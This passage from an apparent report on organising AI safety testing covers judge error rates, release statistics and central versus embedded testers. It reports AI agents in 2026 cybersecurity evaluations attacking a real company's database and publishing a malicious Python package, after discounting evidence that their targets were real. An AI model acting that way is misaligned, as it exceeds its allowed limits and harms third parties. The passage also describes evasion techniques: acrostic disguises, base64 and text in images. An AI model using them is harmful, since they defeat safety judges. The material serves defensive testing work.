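The largest of these comparisons is in Chinese. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven judges on about 35,000 answers that four recent models gave to disguised harmful requests. WildGuard, which raised the fewest false alarms, caught only 23% of the unsafe answers. YuFeng-XGuard caught the most, 64%, but wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones.

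The last column of the table applies the formula to each judge's error rates, assuming that 2% of outputs are failures. That is within the 0.9% to 3.4% range that Yang and colleagues found when they gave the four models undisguised harmful requests.

| Judge | Failures caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Alarms that were real in the study | Alarms that would be real if 2% of outputs were failures |
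|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with criteria (Wan and colleagues) | 81% | 0.8% | 83% | 67% |
| OpenAI moderation (Wan and colleagues) | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | 11% |
| AI judge (*SARSteer*) | 98% | 14% | 81% | 13% |
| WildGuard (Yang and colleagues) | 23% | 3.1% | 65% | 13% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Yang and colleagues) | 64% | 12% | 56% | 9% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. Most of the Chinese judges agreed with the reference labels more often when the requests weren't disguised. The labels are also imperfect, since Wan and colleagues relied on one person, while Yang and colleagues used other AI models to produce most of their labels and had experts check samples. GPT-4o, the language model in the first row, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, every judge here falls well short of meeting Google's limit,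 which suggests that companies shouldn't send such alarms straight to product teams without another check.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attacks that may send the same request up to 10,000 times and count as successful if a judge flags any answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only 0.2% of safe answers and its errors are independent. After 1,000 attempts, there would be an 86% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every answer was safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers before concluding that an attack works.

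Vulnerability scanners, which send a model many prepared attacks and report how often they succeed, also depend on automated judges. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used free scanner. Most of its built-in judges follow simple rules, such as searching for the wording of a refusal. The researchers compared these judges with a language model on the same answers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

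Across those 22 categories, Garak's built-in judges were right 72% of the time and the language model was right 89% of the time. The researchers checked both against a second language model, which had agreed with a person on 93% of 200 samples. Using the first language model throughout added about $5 to the cost of a scan. The built-in judges were more accurate in four categories, so the best results came from replacing only some of them.

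People can also disagree about whether an alarm is false. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The teams behind a children's app and a comedy app might reasonably want different verdicts, so someone who knows the product should help write the grading rule. Grading can also require expert knowledge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence, so a bank's product team would have good reason to distrust a general-purpose judge.

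### Does cutting false alarms hide severe failures?

One objection to strict limits on false alarms is that they hide rare but severe failures. A company can usually reduce false alarms by making a test flag fewer answers, but the test will then miss more real failures. Yang and colleagues' results show this trade-off within a single judge, Qwen3Guard, which can label an answer safe, unsafe or disputed. Counting disputed answers as unsafe raised the share of failures it caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%.

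Some developers accept many false alarms to avoid missing real bugs. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) describes people on several projects working through large numbers of false positives in case a few were real, though he had been taught that nobody would use a tool that produced many. He quotes one user who thought an expensive and erratic tool was worthwhile because it caught bugs that human developers missed. A reader guessed which tool this was and called it "the bane of my existence".

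Whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how much harm the failure would do as well as how likely the alarm is to be real, so setting the same limit on false alarms for every test would be a mistake. If 2% of alarms are real and each takes 10 minutes to check, finding one real failure takes a little over eight hours. That time is well spent if the failure would give someone working instructions for a weapon, but not if it's a slightly rude reply.

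But sending every alarm to product teams can hide severe failures too. People who receive too many false alarms tend to stop responding to real ones (alarm fatigue). Facebook found that a single code change could generate hundreds of errors, warnings and success messages, and that an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important warning could get lost. The company began measuring how many tasks led to a "meaningful action", such as a human comment or a code change, and removed automated reporters that produced mostly noise.

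Central triage avoids some of this conflict, because a company can keep a sensitive test running without showing its raw results to product teams. But the specialists can get alarm fatigue too, so they need their own limit on false alarms. Some failures never raise an alarm. Yang and colleagues disguised requests so that a model spelled out a harmful message with the first character of each line, and all seven judges missed most of the unsafe answers. Finding failures like these takes a different test, or a person who thinks to look for them.

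### Can AI do the triage?

AI might make noisy tests practical by sorting the alarms before a person sees them. Results from ordinary code are encouraging. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 static analysis alarms from the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Developers had found that 328 were false, and checking each alarm took them 10 to 20 minutes on average. A method that combined language models with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, and the researchers report that it kept a high share of the real bugs. If it kept all 105 real bugs, between 84% and 94% of the remaining alarms would be real, compared with 24% before. The methods they tested cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

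Suppose an AI system could do nearly as well with the 670 alarms in the worked example, removing 95% of the false ones and keeping 95% of the real ones. About 171 real alarms and 25 false ones would remain, so 87% would be real. That is close to Google's limit, and filtering the alarms would cost about $80 at Tencent's highest price. The company would miss nine real failures because of the filtering, on top of the 20 that the test had already missed.

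It's less clear that AI can sort alarms about harmful answers this well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Four other automated judges then tried to tell the real alarms from the false ones, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Taking a vote among them didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. These were older, specialized judges, so current models may do much better. But alarms about code may also be easier to triage, because a system can often trace whether a program could reach the supposed bug, while the harm in an answer can depend on context and judgment.

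AI triage is also unlikely to catch failures that the first test missed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security holes in code and gave them notes from a static analysis tool, some of them falsified. The models tended to look for and find safety checks that the notes wrongly listed as missing. But they tended to accept false notes that a check was present, and the share of real security holes they detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. Having a model verify each note in a separate step restored 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and could have been due to chance.

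A central team can estimate how many real failures its AI triage discards by reading a random sample of the discarded alarms. In the worked example, the system would discard about 475 alarms, including the nine real ones. Reading 100 of them would turn up about two real failures on average and take about 17 hours at 10 minutes each. For severe harms, the team might read all 475, which would take about 80 hours.

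## Which lessons from code checking carry over to AI safety tests?

The successful code checks at Google and Facebook were well timed, and they shared four other features. Each warning pointed to a line that the developer could usually change, and the same code normally produced the same warning. Most people agreed that a crash was a fault, and the analysis took minutes. AI safety tests often lack at least one of these features, so only some of the lessons from code checking apply to them.

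### Finding something to fix

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes two operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team that show the difference. In the first, a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, which is common video software, and an attacker could upload a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. The product's developers installed a newer version and cut it off from the network. In the second, the red team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. If most of the bosses are men and most of the secretaries are women, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Someone could change the product's instructions or retrain the model, but either change might also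 alter unrelated images.

When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the red team often doesn't know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. By contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues call traditional security flaws "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity."

Product teams have the same trouble with their own tests, and it affected 17 of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. Another described problems caused by a combination of six parts, which the team could trace only by developing a separate set of tests.

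Sometimes the product team can't fix the problem. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that ethical problems are often infeasible to fix once a model is trained and deployed, and that some require a redesign because they come from the way the team defined its task. Early warnings matter even more for these problems than for bugs, but they should come when a team is deciding what to build, before there is any code to review.

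The fault may also be in a model that another team or company owns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this divides the knowledge needed to fix the fault. The model's developers may not see how people use the finished product, and the product's developers may know little about how the model was built.

One of the main lessons from Facebook is that Infer's comments worked partly because they reached the person who had just changed the code. This lesson is weaker for AI products, because a supplier's model update can make a product start failing when nobody in the product team has changed anything. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of Microsoft product teams, quotes a manager who said that after a change of model or prompt "you have to go through everything again." Tests therefore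 need to run when the model changes too, and someone has to be responsible for the results. If several products fail after the same update, the results should probably go to a central team, which can compare the failures and report them to the model's owner once.

Some AI failures have local fixes. If an assistant refunds the wrong account, the product team can add ordinary code that checks who owns the account before any money moves. Teams can make other failures easier to locate. One interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study links every test to a written requirement, so a failed test at least shows which requirement the product broke. A team could also give the model the correct document by hand. If the answer is still wrong, the system that fetches documents can't be the only problem.

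### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

One of Nahar and colleagues' 26 interviewees said the hardest part of working with language models was deciding what a bug is, and that the team had "gotten into so many arguments" about it. What counts as a bug can depend on the product. An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study explained that a list of forbidden words works badly for a music catalogue, because song lyrics contain all of them and some artists have offensive names. It can also depend on the user. Another team thought their chatbot sounded fine until a young Black woman told them it was patronizing.

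Fixing one kind of failure can cause another. A Microsoft team learned from a user's public complaint that its safeguards were blocking harmless requests. A product that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, so a safety test should also check that the product answers harmless requests.

Programmers disagree about coding style, so Google allowed compiler errors only for problems of correctness. A company could do the same with AI by automatically blocking a release only for failures that nobody there would defend, such as showing one customer another customer's medical records. People who know the product can judge the disputed cases.

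Engineers may also expect an AI system to pass every test, as they do with unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the required result. A Microsoft interviewee said that engineers often treat AI benchmarks this way, when 63 failures might just show the limits of the system. In the accompanying survey, 43.3% of respondents had tried tests that accept a range of answers instead of a single correct one. Fewer than 3% of the people invited responded to the survey, so its percentages may not represent Microsoft as a whole.

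### Three failures, then seven

Suppose a product fails 3 of 300 test prompts and its next version fails 7. The increase from 1% to 2.3% may be due to chance, because the 300 prompts are only a sample of what users might ask, and the product may answer the same prompt differently next time.

The 95% interval for the first version's true failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A run of 300 prompts would produce three or more failures 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer equally often if it were at the upper limit. The same method gives the second version an interval of about 0.9% to 4.7%.

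The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the product got worse. A better check is to assume the two versions are equally safe. Chance would then split the ten failures at least as unevenly as seven to three about 34% of the time. The new version may be worse, but this test is weak evidence for it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against the usual textbook formula for such intervals, which relies on a large sample. For 3 failures in 300, the formula gives a range of −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures in 300, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the product never fails. The exact method used above gives an upper limit of 1.2%, or about one answer in 80. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious and prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives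 0.3% to 2.9% for 3 failures in 300.

A rule that blocks a release whenever failures increase would often block releases that are no less safe than before. If the true failure rate stayed at 1%, a new run of 300 prompts would still produce more than three failures about 35% of the time. If every product at the invented company had failed 3 of 300 prompts, and none of the month's 80 changes affected safety, the rule would block about 28 of them.

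Developers would soon learn to rerun the test until it passed, which would also let worse versions through. A version whose true failure rate had doubled to 2% would have a 15% chance of passing on the first run and a 38% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

These figures assume that each run uses new prompts, or that every prompt has the same small chance of failing. If the same three prompts fail every time and the others never do, there will be fewer false blocks. The true interval is wider if many of the prompts are rewordings of the same attacks. For example, 300 prompts might consist of 30 attacks, each worded ten ways. A product that resists one wording will often resist the other nine, so the test provides less information than 300 unrelated prompts would.

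It helps to give both versions the same prompts and look at those where the results differ. If the new version repeats all three old failures and adds four, all four changes are for the worse. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The team can then run each of the four prompts 20 times on both versions. If one fails 12 times on the new version and never on the old, that part of the product has almost certainly got worse, whatever the totals. Using totals alone, the team would need roughly 1,500 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2.3%.

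A release rule should also treat severe failures differently from mild ones. One confirmed leak of medical records is a good reason to stop a release, even if the total number of failures has fallen. For milder failures, the rule could set a maximum acceptable rate and require more testing when the interval includes that rate. If the maximum were 3%, the version with seven failures would need more testing, because its true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

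Many teams have no software that does these calculations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. He adds that industry tools such as promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave didn't show how uncertain their results were. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 65.6% of respondents said that when language models graded the tests, it often took several attempts to tell a real problem from an unreliable test. The automated judge's misclassifications add to the random variation. Building the calculation into a shared tool is a good job for a central team, because it saves 40 product teams from each working out the statistics themselves.

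### Tools that don't fit and work that comes last

Google mostly had to persuade engineers to use its static analysis tools, and persuading people to use responsible AI tools has been harder. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people doing responsible AI work in industry. The studies cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety.

In the earlier studies, many participants had never used or even heard of software for checking fairness or explaining a model's decisions. Since 2023, more participants have reported using such tools and adapting them to their own work. But more than 100 of the papers found that tools and guidelines were poorly suited to particular products, industries or stages of development. For example, much fairness software was designed for systems that sort things into categories, and doesn't help a chatbot team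 look for emotional manipulation over a long conversation.

More than 120 papers reported that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The people doing it often had to work within schedules and budgets set by the teams building the model or feature. A similar number of papers found that even people assigned to this work lacked expertise or training, which can lead them to misuse the tools.

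AI product teams could partly solve the problem of fit by adding their own tests to a central system, as Google's engineers added their own checks to Tricorder, the company's code-checking system. Nineteen of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed proposed tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and many of the researchers designed theirs with practitioners.

Low priority may be harder to overcome in AI safety testing than in code checking. When a bug crashes an app, the app's developers usually hear about it, and their own product suffers. A biased answer may harm someone who never learns that other users got a better one. Product teams therefore have less reason to look for such failures, and making tests quick and convenient may help less with AI safety than it did with Infer.

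The review is better evidence of what practitioners complain about than of what would help them, because interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers and only two reported controlled experiments. The number of papers that mention a problem also doesn't show what share of companies have it, especially when researchers set out to ask about obstacles. The apparent growth in adoption comes largely from comparing studies of different people, so changes in whom researchers interviewed could explain some of it. Most of the studies concerned predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI.

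### Sorting tests by cost and expertise

Some AI safety tests are quick enough to run on every change, like a code check, but others need days of a specialist's time. Microsoft already separates the two to some extent. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarks, which measure known harms. The company's AI Red Team adapts its attacks to each product and looks for new kinds of harm, while other teams run the standard benchmarks. In one operation, the red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a telephone-style scam without human help.

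Automation can take over part of the specialists' work. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free red-teaming tool, can rewrite prompts, run known attacks and score the answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they relied on experts. They also think people need to judge how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. NAAIMES (2026) is a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes. It leaves red teaming out of its scope, but notes that some red teaming, such as testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, can be automated.

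The table sorts tests by what they require. The times are rough estimates and will vary between products.

| Test | Time and expertise | When to run it | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known past failures | Minutes, no specialist | Every change to the product or model | Product team |
| Fixed set of several hundred prompts | Minutes to hours, someone to check doubtful results | Every change, or nightly if it is slow | Product team, using central tools and statistics |
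| Automated attacks that vary their prompts | Hours, someone who can interpret the results | Major changes, and on a schedule | Central team at first, then trained product teams |
| Expert judgment of medical, legal or similar answers | Days, scarce experts in the subject | New uses and major changes | Product team with outside experts |
| Open-ended attacks and severe misuse | Days or weeks, scarce safety specialists | New capabilities and high-risk launches | Central team |

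The first two rows are the closest to static analysis, so the lessons about fast results, clear messages and delivery during normal work should mostly apply to them. If the invented company ran 300 fixed prompts on each of its 80 monthly changes, it would generate 24,000 answers a month. Software could grade them and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Many teams don't yet automate even this much. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 29.6% of respondents had tried running automated evaluations on a schedule.

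Specialists can also save product teams from running irrelevant tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of harmful requests written in base64, which encodes text as letters, numbers and symbols. A large model may be able to decode and obey such a request, but a small model that can't read base64 doesn't need that test. Any given model also needs more thorough testing when it summarizes patient records than when it helps people write stories.

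The work in the last row resembles a security investigation more than a code check. Placing one of these specialists in every product team would be expensive, and some teams would seldom need them. But specialists can turn what they discover into routine tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one model usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often obeyed the same kind of request written on an image. The attack took ingenuity to find, but once a specialist has saved a set of such images, any product team using that model can test it with them after every change.

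Passing the saved test shows only that the product resists those particular images. A team might block their exact wording without fixing the weakness, so the same attack in a different typeface or language might still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend several rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 language models. They write from their own experience and don't report how often repairs held. If they are right, the central team has to reserve time to retest products. At the invented company, each retest would use one of the 24 examinations its specialists can do in a month.

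## What does a central team do well, and where does it lose touch with products?

Open-ended attacks on an AI product take days of work by people who are hard to hire. A company that puts those people in a central team can send them to whichever product needs them most and reuse the tests they write.

Suppose a specialist at the invented company needs three working days to write a good test for a newly discovered attack. If each of the 40 product teams wrote its own test just as quickly, the company would spend 120 days. If the central team wrote one test and each product team spent half a day fitting it to its product, the total would be 23 days. The saving depends on how similar the products are. If the shared test suited only 20 of them and the other 20 teams had to write their own, the total would rise to 73 days.

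### The case for one owner

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that half of 12 experts agreed that companies should centralize the management of responsible AI (RAI). Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at the clothing retailer H&M, said that "someone needs to be in charge" of the strategy. Paula Goldman of Salesforce said that engineering, security, product and legal staff often each handle part of the work, and that somebody has to look at all of it together.

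David Hardoon, who runs a data company in the Philippines, argued that centralizing the work makes it easier to standardize and cheaper to coordinate. Without a common standard, one product team might release a chatbot that fails 3% of hostile prompts while another holds back one that fails 1% of the same prompts, and nobody would notice the inconsistency.

However, 11 of the 12 experts wanted a mixture of central and local management, including at least five of the six who favored centralizing. Hardoon himself would have each part of the company put the rules into practice. These are opinions, some from people who lead this kind of work, and the article doesn't compare how companies with different arrangements performed.

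Google DeepMind's 2024 account of its testing (Weidinger et al.) gives examples of a central group using what it learned from one AI model to test the next. Experience with earlier releases suggested that people would ask about sensitive subjects such as medicine and employment, so the testers paid particular attention to answers on those subjects. Reviews of early models that handled images as well as text showed that the company needed better ways to measure bias across different kinds of input and output, so its researchers developed new tests. A team working on a single text product would have had little reason to develop them.

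The central group also handled work that a product team might not think of. Some tests require people to read harmful material, and a company committee reviewed the plans for protecting these people, which included special training, limits on hours and the right to opt out. Before the first Gemini model came out, the council of senior staff that reviewed safety met to learn how to interpret the upcoming test results.

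Weidinger and colleagues describe their own employer's practice and don't show that it prevented failures. They write mainly about models, but mention that product teams did further testing, such as checks for a particular country or language before a launch there. Their account therefore supports central testing of models better than central testing of products.

### Tests that can do damage

Some tests are dangerous to run. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers remove some of its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack a target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models attacked real organizations.

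In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access. The test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Over four runs, a model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it.

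The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the attacks either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and revised its explanation. It had at first mostly blamed the test set-up, but concluded in September that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect this behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents, so Anthropic wasn't the only specialist developer with such a problem.

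The precautions that Anthropic now asks of outside testers give an idea of the skill required. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several for cybersecurity tests of unreleased models:

- Check before every test that the environment is sealed.
- Have the model try to escape from it first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
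- Make sure the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target will often look for another way.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment.
- Monitor the model throughout, and end the test if it goes outside the limits.

A product team that ran such a test twice a year would probably struggle to do all this well, but two specialist companies got it wrong too. Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, and that a company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked its tests, especially those involving outside partners. So even when experts run the dangerous tests, somebody still has to check their set-up. The misunderstanding was about a basic setting, and a central team and a product team could easily have a similar one, for instance about whether a test account is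 connected to real customers' money.

Having one organization in charge did help with the response. Anthropic began its review on a Thursday, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified three incidents by Friday. If 40 product teams had been running their own tests, the company would first have had to find out who was running what. Even so, the first search missed some relevant records, including those of the fourth incident.

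This argument applies to a small share of tests. A product team can safely run 300 fixed prompts on a chatbot that only produces text. But if the product can send email or issue refunds, even a routine test could do real damage, so a central team might provide a sealed copy of the company's systems for product teams to test in.

### Product teams that don't know whom to ask

A central team can't help people who have never heard of it. In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people at ten organizations between April and June 2022, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff. A recruitment agency found people who already dealt with responsible AI in their jobs. Fifteen worked at large companies, and all but one worked for a US-based organization. The interviews lasted 65 minutes on average, and the researchers sorted the responses into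 themes.

Some of the organizations had central teams that advised others on responsible AI, but people in product teams didn't always know whom to contact, or when. A manager who ran one of these programs at a large technology company said its internal web pages "point you in all different types of directions." Some product teams came to the program willingly, with a list of possible harms and ideas for dealing with them. Others came because someone had told them to. These teams had thought little about harms and needed longer conversations. Still others had been told to find help with their AI work, but "they don't know about us," the manager said.

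Product teams can also receive central decisions without the reasoning behind them. An engineer at a large company imagined that many of the discussions about a model's values took place "above my pay grade." By the time a project reached this engineer, someone else had approved it on ethical grounds and decided what to implement. An engineer in that position may not recognize a problem that the earlier discussion did not cover.

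A central team could reply that these problems are easy to fix. The company could require every product team to name a contact person, automatically notify the central team of each planned release, and hold regular office hours for questions. In one program that Varanasi and Goyal describe, a session usually lasted 30 minutes and included an expert and a facilitator. One such session a month with each of the invented company's 40 product teams would take 40 hours of its central specialists' time, or about 4% of the 960 hours they work.

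However, requiring contact adds to the specialists' workload because it brings in more of the teams that come only when told. These teams need longer conversations, and the specialists already have time to examine only 24 of the company's 80 monthly changes.

The interviews were done before ChatGPT's release and covered responsible AI in general, so they are weak evidence about how product teams treat AI safety testers now. The account of teams that couldn't find the central program also comes from just one manager. But the study recruited people already involved in responsible AI, and product teams with no such person may know even less about where to get help.

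The same study suggests that people can get used to central teams over time. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established procedures and dedicated staff, such as compliance departments. They found newer concerns, such as explaining a model's decisions, harder to handle. Some of the confusion may therefore have come from the central teams being new.

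### What a central team doesn't hear about

Even a well-known central team may not know how each product works or what has gone wrong with it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment of a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. Each unit had its own data systems and made its own decisions about AI. The researchers, from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH, planned to run the assessment from June 2024 to May 2025.

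The multinational had a central charter that called for AI to be fair, explainable and respectful of privacy. The charter formally applied to every unit, but head office was still working out how to check compliance. In practice, the influence of central guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who championed it. Some units included fairness in their routine tests, while others measured only how well their systems performed.

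Head office had also supplied tools, including some for measuring fairness, but staff were unsure how to apply them. Questions such as "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" often went unanswered. The systems under assessment included product recommendations and sales forecasts. Testing whether different groups of customers get equally good results clearly makes sense for recommendations but may mean nothing for a forecast of how many handbags a shop will sell, so a central team can't choose the right test from the charter alone.

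Often there was also no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project. When something went wrong after release, the unit might deal with it without telling the rest of the company. A central team can't turn one product's failure into a test for the others if it never hears about the failure, which weakens one of the best arguments for centralizing.

The assessment itself shows how hard it is to judge products from outside. The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents and had no access to the systems' code or data, so they could find out whether a unit said it tested for fairness, but not whether its system was fair. They also found it important to present the assessment as a chance to learn, since people who expect to be asked what they did wrong may become defensive. A central team that both advises product teams and polices them may therefore hear less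 about their problems.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a mixed design in response. Head office would set minimum standards, provide tools and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, and give business units a way to report tools that don't suit them. The units would do the testing and report incidents. More than half of the multinational's AI systems were developed jointly with head office, so the central team could try its guidance on those first. The proposal seems sensible, but the researchers haven't tested whether it leads to safer products.

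### Choosing what to examine

Central review can also become a bottleneck. In the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralizing, arguing that sending every project through the same checks becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex. The usual answer is to sort changes by risk, as Microsoft does by asking questions about each planned release.

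The company then has to decide which changes count as dangerous. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team with a broad remit will create bottlenecks, while a narrow one may miss risks elsewhere in the company. At the invented company, a checklist that marked 40 of the 80 monthly changes as high-risk would overwhelm specialists who can examine 24. If it marked only 10, the specialists would have time to spare, but a dangerous change it missed could go out without their review.

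Specialists can find such mistakes by examining a few supposedly low-risk changes at random. Suppose the checklist marks 20 changes as high-risk, and the specialists use their other four examinations on a random sample of the remaining 60. If six of those 60 are dangerous, the sample has about a 35% chance of including at least one in any month, and a 73% chance over three months. That is too slow to protect users from a particular bad release, but the specialists would soon learn that the checklist needs work.

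### Handing work to a team with other plans

A central team also depends on product teams to act on what it produces. In *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) studied a similar dependence at a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees. Their study was about building AI, not testing it, and "embedded" in the title refers to AI that is part of a larger product. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they held 18 interviews with 15 people and observed two teams for ten days each.

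The first was a temporary innovation team of seven, developing an AI system to read documents in insurance cases. The second was a permanent product team of about ten, which would eventually take over the system. The innovation team benefited from being separate because it could choose its own tools and working rhythm and didn't have to maintain what it built. One member said that if the team had to own its solutions, its "innovation curve" would flatten.

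The innovation team needed the product team's approval to change the product's code, but the project wasn't in the product team's plans. A member of the product team said that with luck they might spend "ten percent, on the side" on AI. The innovation team complained that approvals took too long, and members wrote that the collaboration sometimes felt like "a cold shoulder."

The product team also had complaints. One member said that the innovation team had connected an AI component to an application the company's advisers used every day, and that the advisers had noticed disruptions. The two teams' managers met regularly, but the developers had hardly spoken to one another.

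Central testers could easily end up in the same position. They work on safety full time, while the product team has to fit their findings in around its other work. The testers do ask for less than the innovation team did, since their findings usually require repairs to a product the team already owns. But a safety repair, unlike a new AI feature, often gives the team nothing to show its customers, so the testers could find it even harder to get attention.

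The study covers one company, and the researchers finished collecting data before the planned handover. It therefore shows strain between the teams but not whether the handover failed.

A central team could reduce the strain by agreeing on repair time with the product team before testing starts. Stray and colleagues recommend that the two sides align their plans, make sure the receiving team has time to take part, and seat together the people who depend on each other. Sharing a building may not be enough. When the product team moved to the floor below the innovation team, one product team member noticed no difference. A central team also needs the other team's agreement or a senior manager's support to secure time in that team's schedule.

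Tools that product teams can run themselves would reduce handovers, provided the tools work with the product's software. The Norwegian company's data scientists wrote in the programming language Python, but the company allowed only Java in finished products. Reviewers rejected one AI system that was ready to use in Python, and it had to be translated into Java. A central team could avoid similar trouble by finding out what software each product team uses before writing the tests.

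The Norwegian company was already moving its data scientists closer to its products. They had traditionally worked outside the software teams as "internal consultants", but the innovation team had two as full members, and the product team gained one during the study. A manager explained that turning a pilot on someone's desktop into part of a working system had involved too many dependencies on other teams.

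## Does a champion or specialist in each team spread testing?

The Norwegian company moved data scientists closer to its products because work kept stalling between teams. An AI company could move its safety testers for the same reason. A tester inside a product team hears about new features early and can ask a colleague for a fix without sending a request to another department.

### The case for embedding

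Suppose a product team wants to let its customer-service assistant issue refunds. A central tester might first see the feature a week before launch, after the team has connected the model to customer accounts and promised a release date. An embedded tester would be in the planning meeting and could suggest that ordinary code check who owns the account before issuing a refund. Late testing seems to be common. The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China often began when a design was already hard to change.

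An embedded tester also learns things nobody has written down, such as how customers misuse the product or which database contains old addresses. That knowledge can lead to tests that a central specialist wouldn't think of. Similarly, engineers outside Google's Tricorder team wrote most of Tricorder's analyzers.

Colleagues may also be more persuasive than a distant department. In Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools*, the computer scientist Emerson Murphy-Hill says seeing a coworker use a tool is a more effective "testimonial" than an outside recommendation.

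The main drawback of embedding a specialist in one team is that she sees a narrower range of work. At the invented company, a central specialist examines 48 changes a year from 40 products, while an embedded specialist sees only her team's 24. She would know her product thoroughly but might not hear about an attack that worked on another team's product last month. Her team may also put pressure on her as a launch approaches.

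### Specialists and champions

*Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), an analysis of practitioners' webinars, treats embedding specialists and appointing champions as separate practices. Some speakers recommended mixed teams that include security staff, because developers didn't want to be responsible for security or weren't sure who was. Others discussed champions, who help the team communicate and share knowledge.

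Most of the research in this area concerns champions or ordinary colleagues, so the case for a full-time specialist in every team rests largely on the reasoning above. Evidence about champions is easy to cite in support of specialists, partly because people use the same words for both. For example, Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, argue for a "satellite" of security expertise "embedded within development teams". In the industry survey they used, a satellite consists mainly of developers and other product staff with an interest in security, so their argument supports champions more than full-time testers.

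### Do developers follow their colleagues?

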